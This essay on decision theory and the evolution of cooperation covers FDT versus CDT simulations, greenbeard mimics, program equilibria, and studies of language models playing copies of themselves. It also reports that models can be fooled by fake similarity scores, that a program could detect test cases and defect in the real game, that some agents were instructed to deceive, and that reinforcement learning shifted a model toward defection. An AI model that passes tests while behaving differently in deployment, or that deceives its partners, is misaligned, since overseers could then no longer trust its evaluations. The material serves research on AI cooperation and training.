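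An agent's payoff doesn't depend on how common its type is, so a single FDT mutant among CDT agents would earn the full 9,910. This contest also tests a different ability than the prisoner's dilemma does. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that leaving the 1,000 in a transparent box is equivalent to paying the driver in Parfit's hitchhiker. An updateless CDT agent, which chooses a rule before it sees the boxes, would therefore do as well as FDT.

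With randomly chosen parameters, FDT took over in three runs out of six. If the predictor's accuracy is q and the two prizes are A and B, an FDT agent leaves A behind only when

(2q − 1) B > q A

For example, if the predictor is right 60 per cent of the time, B must be more than three times A. When the condition fails, FDT agents take both boxes and earn the same as CDT agents, which may be why FDT did not take over in the other three runs.

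A third experiment uses a guessing game to support the broader claim that FDT also performs well on classical problems in game theory.

None of these contests includes EDT agents. A commenter raised this on the online forum LessWrong, where the user the gears to ascension (2023) had shared the study in a post titled *Paper*. The commenter considered CDT an obviously inferior opponent. In the prisoner's dilemma, an EDT agent that treats its choice as evidence about its own kind would make the same calculation as an FDT agent and would therefore also beat CDT.

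If EDT and FDT agents competed with the same payoffs and accurate type labels, both could recognise their own kind. Each would earn 6.7 against its own type and 4.15 against the other, so the more common type would win regardless of which procedure was better. The two do get different results when the boxes are transparent, because an EDT agent that can see the 10,000 takes both boxes and ends up with the same 1,100 as a CDT agent.

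Other commenters in the *Paper* thread made a similar point with a single transparent box containing either $1 or $100. A predictor puts in $100 for agents that would leave a lone dollar behind and $1 for agents that would take it, and it follows this rule 99 per cent of the time. EDT agents then average $1.99 and FDT agents $99. EDT's defender replied that one should compare agents only after they have seen the same amount, and an agent facing a dollar is better off taking it. Whether or not this is the right way to judge rationality, selection depends on what each type earns over all its games, and EDT agents face a dollar in most of theirs.

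The result for transparent boxes also depends on how the predictor works. Neal suggests that FDT may recommend taking both boxes if the predictor only sorts people into categories, as in the eye-colour example. An FDT agent that reasoned this way would have no advantage over a CDT agent.

There seems to be no published replication of Topper's simulations. The closest recent work is *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026), which reports that signals of similarity can lead language models to cooperate. It measures similarity in several ways, including how often two models give the same answers to questions about Newcomb-like problems. Two random policies would agree on about 34 per cent of those questions. This agreement rate depends on the models' conclusions, whereas the signal in Topper's prisoner's dilemma only names a type.

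### Can FDT do worse than CDT?

In the simulations with the original payoffs and three possible signals, FDT never does worse than CDT when only these two types compete, though this does not establish that the result holds under other conditions. FDT agents can always fall back on defecting, and the table of thresholds shows that they always wait to cooperate until they are common enough for cooperation to give them an advantage.

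But this depends on how errors work. When an FDT agent decides whether to cooperate on the FDT signal, it expects a return only if both agents have identified each other correctly. At an accuracy of 0.9, this happens in 81 per cent of meetings between FDT agents. Selection instead depends on how much more often FDT agents cooperate with each other (90 per cent of the time) than with CDT agents (5 per cent). This difference is 85 percentage points, more than 81, so the FDT agent is slightly too cautious. If the only possible signals are CDT and FDT, the difference is 80 points and the agent is slightly too willing to cooperate.

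The effect is negligible when signal accuracy is 0.9 but matters when signals are less accurate. Suppose a signal with only two values is right 65 per cent of the time and nearly everyone is an FDT agent. FDT agents cooperate with partners whose signal indicates FDT, and they earn 5.95 on average. A rare CDT agent earns 6.10, because the 35 per cent of partners that misidentify it cooperate with it. CDT therefore spreads until FDT agents fall to about 64 per cent of the population and stop cooperating. CDT agents also beat FDT agents when types are hidden, again because what an agent calculates to be best can differ from what succeeds under selection.

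A larger problem is that the simulation assigns the labels and no type can fake them. Suppose a mutant always defects but produces the FDT signal as reliably as a real FDT agent. Among FDT agents that still cooperate in response to that signal, the mimic earns 4 + 0.9 × 6 = 9.4, while the FDT agents earn 6.7 from one another. The mimic stays 2.7 ahead in any mixture of the two types, so it takes over if strategies are fixed.

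FDT agents that know how common mimics are can limit the damage but not prevent it. They stop cooperating once fewer than 5/9 of the agents that produce the FDT signal are genuine FDT agents. In a population of only FDT agents and mimics, this happens when mimics reach about 44 per cent. Just before that point, FDT agents earn 4.3 and mimics earn 7. Afterwards everyone defects and earns 4, so mimics no longer gain on FDT agents, but nobody benefits from cooperation.

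The transparent boxes are harder to cheat in this way if the predictor predicts acts rather than just reading labels. An agent labelled FDT that would take both boxes would then usually find the second one empty. Yudkowsky and Soares draw a similar distinction between fair and unfair tests of a decision theory. They accept that it is unfair to reward or punish agents directly for the procedure they use, but see nothing unfair in responding to a prediction of what they will do. In the prisoner's dilemma simulation, the signal identifies an agent's procedure and FDT agents respond to it, so part of FDT's advantage comes from the label.

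Agents that do not reason at all could also have matched FDT's success by following a hard-wired rule to cooperate when the signal indicates their own type and otherwise defect. At a signal accuracy of 0.9, such agents would earn exactly as much as the FDT agents they replaced whenever they made up more than 6.5 per cent of the population. FDT's calculation helps when the type is very rare, because FDT agents then defect. The hard-wired agents keep cooperating with partners that the signal has wrongly identified, and so earn about 0.15 less per game than CDT agents.

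But the hard-wired rule can also do better than FDT. At an accuracy of 0.6 with three possible signals, agents that follow the rule beat CDT agents once they make up more than half the population, while FDT agents do not cooperate until they make up 62.5 per cent. At a 60 per cent share, hard-wired agents score 0.12 more per game than CDT agents, while FDT agents only tie with CDT agents.

### Choosing the whole rule at once

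FDT agents in the prisoner's dilemma choose an action for each signal separately, so they miss some chances to cooperate. When nearly everyone is an FDT agent, most CDT signals are mistakes. An FDT agent that sees one still defects, because its partner has probably seen a different signal, in which case changing the function's output for the CDT signal would not change what the partner does.

Yudkowsky and Soares mention in a footnote that agents in their preferred version of FDT choose a complete policy, or mapping from observations to acts. They say that this makes a difference in some problems with several agents. *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory* (McAllister, 2011) describes a similar correction to updateless decision theory, an earlier relative of FDT developed by Wei Dai. Before it looks at its input, the corrected algorithm, UDT1.1, calculates the expected utility of every mapping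 from inputs to outputs and selects the best one. It then looks up the act that this mapping prescribes for the input it has received.

Topper did not simulate agents of this kind, but his payoffs make it possible to work out what they would do. Suppose they compete only with CDT agents, the signal still has three values, and it is still right 90 per cent of the time. If such an agent cooperates with its own kind with probability u and with CDT agents with probability v, it earns 4 + 3u on average against the former and 4 − 3v against the latter. There are eight possible rules. The best one depends on the share of CDT agents:

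| CDT agents' share | Best rule | Payoff against own kind | Payoff against CDT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 5.3% | cooperate on every signal | 7.00 | 1.00 |
| 5.3% to 50% | defect only on the CDT signal | 6.85 | 3.70 |
| 50% to 94.7% | cooperate only on the FDT signal | 6.70 | 3.85 |
| Above 94.7% | always defect | 4.00 | 4.00 |

When CDT agents are rare, the best policy is to ignore the signal and cooperate with everyone. Defecting on the CDT signal would earn 2.7 more against CDT agents but 0.15 less against one's own kind. The expected gain and loss are equal when CDT agents make up 5.3 per cent of the population.

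A population of these agents earns 7, compared with 6.7 if they considered each signal separately, but it is much easier to invade. A rare CDT agent would earn 10 because everyone would cooperate with it. Among agents that cooperate only on the FDT signal, a rare CDT agent would earn 4.3, less than the 6.7 the others would earn.

Whole-rule agents would not stop CDT agents from invading at first, even if they knew about the invasion. If 3 per cent of the population are CDT agents, a whole-rule agent earns 6.82 by cooperating with everyone and would earn about 6.76 by defecting when it sees the CDT signal. It cooperates with everyone because that maximises its own payoff, even though it gives the CDT agents 9.82. Selection depends on how the two types' payoffs compare, so CDT spreads.

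CDT does not spread far, because once CDT agents exceed 5.3 per cent of the population, the others start to defect on the CDT signal. CDT agents then earn about 4.6 while the others earn 6.7, so the CDT share falls until cooperating with everyone is the best rule again. CDT would therefore persist at around 5 per cent of the population, whereas agents that consider each signal separately would drive it out except for new mutants.

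## Recognising one's own kind, and being imitated

Topper's FDT agents could rely on the labels they saw because the simulation assigned them. In a living population, a label is an inherited trait, and a mutation can separate it from the behaviour that usually accompanies it. Recognition can still replace kinship as a source of correlation, but how long that correlation lasts depends on how hard it is for defectors to imitate cooperators.

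### Green beards

In 1964 Hamilton imagined a gene that gives its carriers a visible trait, lets them notice that trait in others and makes them help anyone who has it. Richard Dawkins used a green beard as the trait in *The Selfish Gene* (1976), and such genes are now called greenbeard genes. *Selfish genetic elements* explains that the example separates relatedness at the gene responsible for helping from relatedness across the whole genome. Two strangers with green beards may have no recent ancestor in common, but if one helps the other, the help still goes to a carrier of the gene.

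Suppose a few signallers appear among keepers in the donation game. They send a signal that does not lower their payoff, give to anyone else who sends it and keep otherwise. If signallers make up a share s of the population, each earns s × (2 − 1) = s on average, while keepers earn 0. Signallers can therefore spread from any starting share, although slowly at first because they seldom meet. Hard-wired givers cannot spread this way when partners meet at random, because they waste most of their gifts on keepers.

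Suppose a mutation produces a mimic, which sends the signal but keeps instead of giving. If mimics make up a share m, signallers earn 2s − (s + m) = s − m and mimics earn 2s, so mimics always earn s + m more. With a baseline fitness of 10, a population that starts with 99 signallers for each mimic has equal numbers of both after about 50 generations. The signallers then continue to decline until nobody gives and the signal no longer carries any information about its sender.

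Biologists call such mimics falsebeards and expect them to make green beards rare. *Green beards in the light of indirect genetic effects* notes that the signal and the help must come from the same gene, or from genes so close together that they are almost always inherited together.

Candidates nevertheless exist in nature. In fission yeast, the gene *gsf2* produces a surface protein, and cells with the gene stick preferentially to one another, forming clumps that protect them from stress. The protein is both the label and the means of helping, so a cell can hardly display the label without helping. Even so, *A gradient green-beard gene in fission yeast* reports that cells without the gene reduce the fitness of cells with it when the two grow together, probably through competition.

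Another candidate is the gene *csaA* in the soil amoeba *Dictyostelium discoideum*. When food runs out, the cells gather into a single structure, in which about 20 per cent die to form a stalk that helps the others disperse as spores. Cells that carry *csaA* cooperate with one another, and cells that lack it cheat. But *The greenbeard gene tgrB1 regulates altruism and cheating in Dictyostelium discoideum* points out that *csaA* is an imperfect example, since it has no natural variants that could distinguish one strain from another.

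### The secret handshake

Mimics are a threat only in some games. *Efficiency in evolutionary games* (Robson, 1990) considers games with several evolutionarily stable strategies, some with higher payoffs than others. A population can get stuck on a poor one because anyone who switches alone does worse. Robson introduced a mutant with a costless signal, the "secret handshake" of the paper's subtitle. The mutant plays the usual strategy against non-signallers and the better one against other signallers.

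For example, suppose two players earn 1 each if both follow an old convention, 2 each if both follow a new one, and nothing if they follow different ones. Signallers follow the old convention with residents, earning 1 as residents do with each other, and the new one with other signallers, earning 2, so they spread. A mimic that signals but follows the old convention earns nothing with signallers. Once the new convention is common, it is stable even if the signal disappears.

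In the donation game, by contrast, giving is never the best reply, whatever the partner does. The handshake can start cooperation there, but cooperation lasts only while the handshake is reliable.

### Honest and dishonest faces

People's emotions may reveal whether they are honest. Frank (1987) argued in *If Homo Economicus Could Choose His Own Utility Function* that someone known to blush when lying can have an advantage in situations that require trust. In his model, honest and dishonest people consider a joint venture structured as a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. Honest people cooperate even if they could cheat without punishment, and dishonest people always cheat. Posture, breathing, facial expression and other outward signs help people tell the two types apart, but some honest and dishonest people show the same signs, and reading them takes effort.

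A simplified version with donation-game payoffs shows why the result is a mixture. Suppose honest players can give up 0.2 units of payoff to learn a partner's type for certain, and can then refuse to play, in which case both players get 0 from the venture. Let h be the share of honest players. An honest player earns on average h − 0.2 by inspecting every partner and 2h − 1 by trusting everyone, so inspection is worthwhile only if h is below 0.8.

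When more than 80 per cent of players are honest, nobody inspects, and dishonest players earn 1 more than honest ones. Below 80 per cent, everyone inspects and dishonest players earn nothing, so honesty spreads if at least a fifth of the population starts out honest. The population settles at 80 per cent honest, with honest players inspecting 62.5 per cent of their partners and both types earning 0.6. If everyone became honest, the inspections that protect honesty would only lower players' payoffs, so nobody would have a reason to continue them.

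Errors have a similar effect even if inspection is free. When most people are honest, someone with an ambiguous face is probably honest too, so honest people are better off taking the risk. This gives dishonest people with ambiguous faces more opportunities to cheat.

Koliofotis (2021), however, in *Evolutionary Explanations in Economics*, discusses the biologists Andy Gardner and Stuart West's criticism that Frank's model relies on a green beard. In the model, honest and dishonest people have different distributions of signs, and no dishonest type has the honest distribution. If such a type could arise, it would drive out honesty.

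Koliofotis defends Frank by proposing a "red beard". Sympathy, for instance, might cause both a person's kindness and the expression on their face, so a mutation that removed the kindness by removing the sympathy would also remove the expression. But a mutation might instead weaken the influence of sympathy on action, leaving a person who still feels and shows sympathy but doesn't act on it. Koliofotis replies that evolution usually modifies existing mechanisms instead of building independent ones, so the parts that produce the expression and the kindness may overlap. Nobody has established how much they overlap in humans.

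### When others can see what an agent wants

Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya (2007) found that selfish behaviour survives among randomly paired strangers when preferences are hidden. When players can observe each other's preferences directly, mimicry is impossible and stable behaviour must be efficient, meaning that no other strategy would earn the players more fitness if both used it. In the donation game, the efficient strategy is to give.

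They also considered players who see each other's preferences only with probability p. For outcomes in which everyone plays a single act, the results for full visibility carry over when p is close to 1. The results for hidden preferences mostly carry over when p is close to 0, except that an inefficient outcome that is stable when p is exactly zero may become unstable as soon as p is above zero.

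The donation game illustrates the exception. Suppose a mutant appears in a population of keepers and values mutual giving so highly that it gives whenever it sees that its partner is also a mutant, but otherwise keeps. When two mutants meet, each sees the other's preferences with probability p, so each earns 2p − p = p on average. Mutants paired with keepers earn 0, the same as the keepers. The mutants therefore spread even if p is 0.01.

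Universal giving requires much better visibility. Suppose residents give unless they see that their partner is selfish. A selfish mutant earns 2(1 − p), compared with the residents' 1, so it fails only if p is above 1/2. A giver's partner always gives, while a selfish mutant's partner gives with probability 1 − p, a difference of p. Visibility therefore has the same effect here as relatedness, with the same threshold.

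### Tags

Rick Riolo, Michael Cohen and Robert Axelrod claimed in 2001 that arbitrary markings could sustain cooperation without kinship, memory or reciprocity. Each of their 100 simulated agents had a tag (a number between 0 and 1) and a tolerance. In every generation, each agent met a few others at random and gave to those whose tags differed from its own by no more than its tolerance. A gift lowered the giver's score by 0.1 and raised the recipient's by 1. Agents copied the tags and tolerances of higher-scoring agents, with some mutation. When each agent had three meetings per generation, about 74 per cent of meetings led to a gift.

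Gilbert Roberts and Thomas Sherratt replied in 2002 that the agents had no way to refuse a partner whose tag was identical to their own. Tolerance could not fall below zero, so a tag difference of zero was always within it. Successful agents left exact copies, so many agents shared a tag and had to give to each other. When Roberts and Sherratt allowed agents to refuse, cooperation collapsed. The original rules had excluded mimics, which copy a popular tag but refuse everyone.

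### Programs that read each other

A mimic succeeds because a signaller inspects something other than the behaviour it cares about. Computer programs can inspect each other's code instead. In a program game, each player submits a program that reads the other program's source code and then chooses the player's act. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) traces the simplest cooperative solution to R. Preston McAfee in 1984 and J. V. Howard in 1988. Their program cooperates if the opponent's code is identical to its own and defects otherwise. Moshe Tennenholtz analysed such games in general in 2004 and called a pair of programs a program equilibrium if neither player could gain by submitting a different one.

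In the donation game, two copies of this program earn 1 each, while any other program earns at most 0 against it, so the program is evolutionarily stable. Like signallers, it can also invade a population of keepers, because it earns 0 against them and 1 against its own copies. A mimic cannot exploit it, because any program that behaves differently has different code.

The disadvantage is that a harmless near-copy also has different code. If a programmer adds a comment or renames a variable, the two versions keep when they meet, although each gives to its own copies. The more common version then earns more, so a population can exclude newcomers that would have cooperated. Exact matches are also unlikely among AI agents built on language models. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* notes that the agents would need the same underlying model, numerical precision, surrounding software and instructions.

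Programs can avoid this problem by reasoning about what the opponent will do. One such program, DupocBot, searches for a proof, up to some maximum length, that its opponent will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and otherwise defects. DupocBot cooperates with its own copy if the maximum length is high enough, even though each must prove that the other will find a proof. The logician Martin Löb proved that if a formal system can prove "if this statement is provable, it is true", it can prove the statement. DupocBot is designed to cooperate with its copy if there is a short enough proof that it does, and a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length shows that such a proof exists.

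DupocBot can also cooperate with programs whose code looks nothing like its own, and it never cooperates with one that defects against it. The outcome also depends on what a program does when it finds no proof. CupodBot reverses DupocBot's default, cooperating unless it finds a proof that its opponent will defect. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, proved that DupocBot defects against CupodBot, which cooperates. Exchanging the words "cooperate" and "defect" turns each program into the other, so by symmetry they must act differently. CupodBot must be the one that cooperates, because DupocBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it.

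Duclaux and colleagues then had eight programs compete under the replicator equation, with random pairing and donation-game payoffs of b = 3 and c = 1. Every population they sampled ended in full cooperation, though universal defection was also an equilibrium. DupocBot sometimes took over completely, but more often it shared the population with an unconditional cooperator and a program that cooperates with any program that would cooperate with the unconditional cooperator.

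These three programs all earn 2 from one another, so selection does not preserve DupocBot's share once the defectors have gone. Yet in every fully cooperative equilibrium, at least a ninth of the programs are DupocBot. If random drift reduced its share below that, a program that exploits one of the other two could do better than the residents.

### Partial views and near-copies

Agents rarely have complete access to each other's code. Duclaux and colleagues therefore gave their programs only a probability distribution over possible opponents. They measured transparency as the fraction of uncertainty about the opponent's identity that this information removed. Each program cooperated if it assigned a high enough probability to facing an opponent with which it would normally cooperate.

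The results changed abruptly with transparency. When programs required a probability of 80 per cent and received information about behaviour, every equilibrium was mutual defection at a transparency of 0.47, but every simulated population reached full cooperation at 0.48. When they required only 50 per cent, the threshold was 0.14, or 0.07 if the information was about the form of the code instead. When they required certainty, only full transparency was enough.

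Duclaux and colleagues also proved a general version of the mimic problem. Suppose each player can always replace its program with one that the opponent cannot distinguish from it and that takes any act the player chooses. Then the only outcomes of pure-strategy program equilibria are the pure equilibria of the original game. In the donation game, this means that both players keep. Information about an opponent therefore supports cooperation only if it depends on what the opponent will actually do. For example, if a program can test its opponent only on sample cases, an opponent that recognises the tests can cooperate in them and defect in the actual game.

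In *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2023), Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues studied programs that receive only one number, a noisy measure of how different they are from each other. In the simplest example, each player submits a threshold, and its program cooperates if the number it receives is no higher than that threshold. The number is the difference between the two players' thresholds plus random noise, which is drawn separately for each program and spread evenly between 0 and 1.

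Suppose all players in the donation game have a threshold of 1, so they always give to their own kind. A near-copy with a threshold of 0.9 gives to a resident 80 per cent of the time, while the resident gives to it 90 per cent of the time. If b is 3, the near-copy earns 3 × 0.9 − 0.8 = 1.9, less than the residents' 2, so it cannot invade. But if b is 2, it earns 1, the same as the residents earn from each other.

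Selection then favours the near-copy, because two near-copies earn 0.9 from each other while a resident earns 0.7 from a near-copy. A mutant with a threshold of 0.8 can displace the near-copies in the same way, and this repeats until cooperation has almost gone. The near-copy reduces its own giving by 20 percentage points and its partner's by 10. It therefore loses half a gift in return for each gift it withholds, as with full siblings, whose r is 1/2, so cooperation withstands small changes only if b is more than twice c.

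Oesterheld and colleagues found that these payoffs, with b = 2, allow an equilibrium in which both players always cooperate. But the near-copies show that this equilibrium is not evolutionarily stable. With the same payoffs and bell-shaped noise, players can cooperate at most half the time even in equilibrium.

They also trained neural networks on a more complex prisoner's dilemma, in which the payoff is −1 for full cooperation and −5 for mutual defection. Two networks took turns improving their replies to each other. In all 26 runs that started from random settings, the networks generally ended up defecting. When the researchers first trained each network to do well against its own copy and against randomly generated opponents, 26 of 28 runs ended in partial cooperation. The average payoff across all 28 was about −2.77.

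Similarity-based cooperation could still evolve from defection, despite the failure without this preparation. Two networks that learn from each other never meet their own copies, but in an evolving population, a few mutants that give to their own kind do meet one another, and keepers cannot exploit them.

### Language models as readers

Large language models can write and read programs. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, first tested whether models could predict from a program's code whether it would cooperate for ten rounds with an unconditional cooperator. The best model was right for about 88 per cent of 239 programs. It still scored 84 per cent when the researchers replaced all the names in the code with meaningless strings, so it was not relying only on familiar names.

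In a second experiment, copies of one model, Kimi K2, wrote programs to play each other over ten rounds of revision. Before each revision, they could read the code their opponent had used in the previous round. Some were told to maximise their payoff, others to do so without deception, and others to deceive where this helped. The deceptive agents used feints and tried to exploit their opponents more often, but did not substantially outperform them. The study also examines how such agents fare in an evolving population.

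Language models also respond to similarity scores alone. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* told nine models how similar they were to their partner in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. Six always defected at 0 per cent similarity, became fully cooperative somewhere between 60 and 80 per cent, and always cooperated at 100 per cent. GPT 5.4 mini defected at every level, and in its written reasoning it tended to treat the other player's choice as beyond its control, as a CDT agent would. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most often at 80 per cent similarity, where it did so 70 per cent of the time, but it never cooperated at 100 per cent.

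Many of these models would be easy to deceive. They cooperated about as much whatever the score was based on, and Gemini and Claude models even responded to scores that were pure noise. Models that read a partner's reasoning consistently judged the partner to be very similar. An agent that could obtain a high score and then defect would do well against these models. The experiment involved no selection, so it does not show whether such trust would survive once mimics appeared.

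### What a causal reasoner can use

CDT agents can benefit from recognition if their acts affect what others later see or do. Suppose a partner gives tomorrow only if it sees the agent give today, and the two will meet again with probability w. By giving today, the agent loses 1 and gains an expected 2w, so a selfish CDT agent gives if w is above 1/2.

If the partner has already read the agent's procedure and chosen its own act, a selfish CDT agent is in the same position as in Parfit's hitchhiker. The agent keeps what it has, and a partner that read it accurately will have predicted this and done the same. The agent could have done better only by binding itself in advance.

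Program games provide this kind of commitment. The player who submits the program can be an ordinary CDT agent, because its choice of code causally determines what the opponent's program reads. Oesterheld and colleagues analyse their games from this player's point of view to avoid the dispute over what the agent itself should do. The emotions Frank describes can serve the same purpose. If betraying a trusting partner feels as bad as losing 1.5, a CDT agent that expects its partner to give will give too, and others who can see that feeling have reason to trust it.

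An FDT agent needs no such device, but being readable helps it only when other programs respond to what it will decide. In a population of programs that cooperate only with identical code, its decision can't change their response, so it keeps and earns 0, as a CDT agent would, while the residents earn 1 from one another. Among DupocBots, if they can prove what it will do, an FDT agent gives and earns 1, while a CDT agent keeps and earns 0. Selection would therefore remove CDT agents from that population but not FDT agents.

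FDT shares this advantage with updateless CDT and, in some cases, EDT. An EDT agent that acts before seeing what a DupocBot has done also gives, because its own giving is evidence that the DupocBot has found the proof. Updateless CDT gives because the agent's disposition physically causes what the DupocBot reads. But if an EDT agent were to see the DupocBot's gift before choosing, it would keep. The DupocBot therefore cannot prove that the agent will cooperate, and never gives.

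## What reinforcement learning rewards when a model plays its copies

Developers shape language models by a form of artificial selection called reinforcement learning. The model writes several responses to a prompt, a grader scores them, and the training algorithm adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring responses more likely. Like a type's share of a population, a response's probability grows when the response scores above average and shrinks when it scores below.

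This kind of training can shape a model's decision procedures as well as its actions. Recent models usually write out their reasoning before they answer, so rewarding an answer also reinforces the reasoning that led to it.

Standard reinforcement learning methods reward defection when a model trains against a copy of itself, even though two runs of one model are about as alike as two agents can be. This happens because of which responses the methods compare.

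### Whether the copy changes too

The following calculation does not come from any of the studies discussed below, but it helps to explain their results. In the donation game, let a model give with probability q and its opponent with probability s. The model gains 2 when the opponent gives and loses 1 when it gives itself, so its expected payoff is

2s − q

Suppose q and s are both 0.5, so the model earns 0.5. If q rises to 0.6 while s stays at 0.5, the model's payoff falls to 0.4, so training pushes q down. If the opponent is a copy that changes along with the model, s also rises to 0.6 and the payoff rises to 0.6, so training pushes q up.

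More generally, suppose that any change in q changes s by a fraction r of that amount. The payoff then changes at the rate

2r − 1

for each unit of q, so training increases giving only if r is above 1/2. For any benefit b and cost c the rate is rb − c, which is Hamilton's rule again.

*Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* uses a similar idea to describe how language models reason about partners like themselves. In a "similarity equilibrium", no player expects to gain by switching strategy, assuming each other player would make the same switch with a given probability. This is a Nash equilibrium when the probability is 0, and when it is 1, the equilibrium is whichever strategy is best if everyone uses it. In the paper's prisoner's dilemma, full cooperation is the only similarity equilibrium when the probability exceeds 1/2.

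That definition concerns what a model believes about its partner, but the effect of training depends on what varies between the responses that the grader compares. In standard training, the same weights produce all of these responses, so neither q nor the copy's probability of giving varies between them. The responses differ only in which act the model happened to choose. A response that gives is no more likely to be paired with a copy that gives than a response that keeps is, so relatedness is zero even though the players share every weight.

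### Grading sixteen responses against one another

*Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner's dilemmas* (August 2026) tested how reinforcement learning in games against copies of itself changes a model's views on decision theory. The experiment used Kimi K2.6, a language model from Moonshot AI, and 32 prompts that each described a one-shot prisoner's dilemma against another run of the same model reading the same prompt. In one prompt, two stallholders at a fair choose whether to hold their prices or slash them. In another, each run writes a haiku, and mentioning a river counts as cooperating.

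At each step of training, the model wrote 16 responses to every prompt. The researchers graded each response by the average payoff its act would earn against the other 15. Training ran for 70 steps and produced almost 36,000 responses.

Suppose that k of the 16 responses cooperate and the payoffs are those of the donation game. A defector gets 2 from each of the k cooperators and nothing from the other defectors, so its grade is 2k/15. A cooperator earns 1 with each of the k − 1 other cooperators and loses 1 with each of the 16 − k defectors, so its grade is (2k − 17)/15. The defector's grade is therefore higher by

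2k/15 − (2k − 17)/15 = 17/15

whatever the mix in the group.

| Cooperators in the group | Cooperator's grade | Defector's grade | Group average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1.00 | – | 1.00 |
| 15 | 0.87 | 2.00 | 0.94 |
| 8 | −0.07 | 1.07 | 0.50 |
| 1 | −1.00 | 0.13 | 0.06 |
| 0 | – | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The gap is slightly larger than the cost of giving because no response plays against itself. In a group with k cooperators, each cooperator has k − 1 cooperators among its 15 partners and each defector has k, so r within the group is −1/15. Hamilton's rule then gives 2 × (−1/15) − 1, or −17/15.

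The algorithm reinforces each response according to the difference between its grade and the group average. If all 16 responses cooperate, each earns 1, and if all 16 defect, each earns 0. The algorithm does not compare one group with another, so in both cases every response is exactly average and the weights do not change.

A reader of the study asked whether training favours defection because the average score is subtracted. The researchers answered that the subtraction only reduces noise. If the model cooperates 90 per cent of the time and the group is large, the expected raw score is 0.8 for a cooperating response and 1.8 for a defecting one, so training would favour defection on average even without the subtraction.

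Pairing off the responses instead of averaging over all possible partners would also make learning noisier. In a group of two cooperators and two defectors, random pairing would put the cooperators together one time in three, and training would then reinforce cooperation in that step. The other two times, each cooperator would meet a defector, so defectors would still come out ahead on average.

Average payoffs fell as training continued, and one commenter called this a catastrophic fault in the algorithm. The researchers replied that the algorithm improves performance against a fixed opponent, and that the trained model would do better than the original against any such opponent. Its payoff against itself falls because its copy has also learned to defect. Similarly, keepers in a randomly mixing population spread while the average payoff falls.

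### What changed in Kimi K2.6

The untrained model was willing to cooperate with its copies, and was one of six models in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* that always cooperated at 100 per cent similarity. In the reasoning that the Kimi researchers published for the stallholder prompt, the model held its price at steps 1 and 35 because an identical vendor would reach the same decision. By step 70, it was slashing its price because this paid more whatever the other vendor did. It still noted that the other vendor was identical, but concluded that both would slash their prices.

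The researchers then asked the model, without mentioning any game, which decision theory it thought was correct. In 1,000 samples, it was 3.4 times as likely to name CDT as it had been before training. Most of its other answers favoured FDT and similar theories over EDT.

They also used the 130 attitude questions from DTBench, a decision-theory benchmark that Oesterheld and colleagues introduced in 2024. The model switched from an answer that only EDT supports to one that only CDT supports on 24 questions, and switched the other way on 2. On one more, it switched from an answer that neither theory supports to one that only CDT supports. The net shift from EDT to CDT was about a third of the questions on which the model had previously given an EDT-only answer.

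Only three of the 24 questions were prisoner's dilemmas against copies. Seven involved a predictor, eight several parties, three were stag hunts (games in which cooperating pays only if others cooperate too), and three were abstract. The effect therefore extended well beyond the game used in training. But both questions that moved towards EDT were abstract, so the net change on abstract questions was only one. The evidence that the model's general view changed comes mainly from the open-ended question about the correct theory.

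The model's new answer also depended on how the question was worded. Before training, the model never agreed that it is irrational to cooperate in a twin prisoner's dilemma, and afterwards it agreed in 18 of 20 samples. When asked whether LessWrong, whose users mostly favour cooperating, recommends irrational behaviour in that game, it answered no in all 20 samples both before and after training. Its reasoning about that question usually shifted to the conclusion that cooperation was rational.

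The researchers present the result as evidence that the effect is possible. They chose a very simple environment and a grading method that would make the effect easy to observe, and they think companies are very unlikely to train their models on games that so closely resemble a twin prisoner's dilemma. More realistic training with several agents might push towards CDT more weakly and less consistently, though models could receive much more of it. Other training might also easily override the effect. The researchers have no good estimate of its size in commercial models.

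Some of the prompts may have favoured causal reasoning from the start. Four of them told the model that its choice had no direct or causal effect on the other player's. None used words such as "prisoner", "defect" or "decision theory", but the model reliably recognised the kind of problem it faced.

### When EDT and FDT also defect

In half of the 32 prompts, a lone defector received 10 instead of 2. The defector's advantage then grows with the number of cooperators, from 25/15 with one to 137/15 with fifteen. With these payoffs, even a policy-level reasoner would sometimes defect if it could randomise.

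Suppose each copy cooperates with probability q and decides independently. Both cooperate with probability q² and earn 1 each. With probability 2q(1 − q) only one cooperates, and the two then average 4.5. The expected payoff is

q² + 9q(1 − q) = 9q − 8q²

The expected grade is highest, at about 2.53, when each copy cooperates with probability q = 9/16, compared with 1 if both always cooperate. But a reasoner that follows this policy sometimes cooperates and sometimes defects, so training can favor one action over the other. In a typical group of nine cooperators and seven defectors, each defector's grade is 6 and each cooperator's is 0.07. Training therefore reinforces defection, which lowers q below the value that is best for all the copies.

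The researchers discuss a similar problem with one of their proposals for preventing the effect, which is to teach a model to choose whichever policy it would selfishly want all its copies in the same situation to follow. If a lone defector gets 2, such a model always cooperates, so training has no defecting responses to reinforce. If a lone defector gets 4, the best policy is to cooperate three quarters of the time. The researchers expect that a model with no reliable way to randomise would then drift towards always defecting.

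They suggest giving the model an external source of random numbers. If the model always did what the number indicated, its own decisions would never vary, so training could not favour one decision over another. They also propose telling the model to use CDT in the training games, so that it attributes its behaviour to the instruction and doesn't carry it over to other situations. They warn that this could backfire by producing more of the reasoning that training reinforces.

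An EDT agent may defect against a copy too, if the copy shares its probabilities but not its random choices. An agent that knows exactly how often it cooperates learns nothing about its copy from its own choice, so it defects. If it considers every probability of cooperating from 0 to 1 equally likely, its copy cooperates with probability 2/3 if the agent cooperates and 1/3 if the agent defects. The difference of 1/3 is below the 1/2 needed in the donation game, so the agent still defects. It cooperates if it is sure that it always makes the same choice but is unsure which one. When a lone defector gets 10, an EDT agent must be more than 11/12 sure that its copy will match its choice in order to cooperate.

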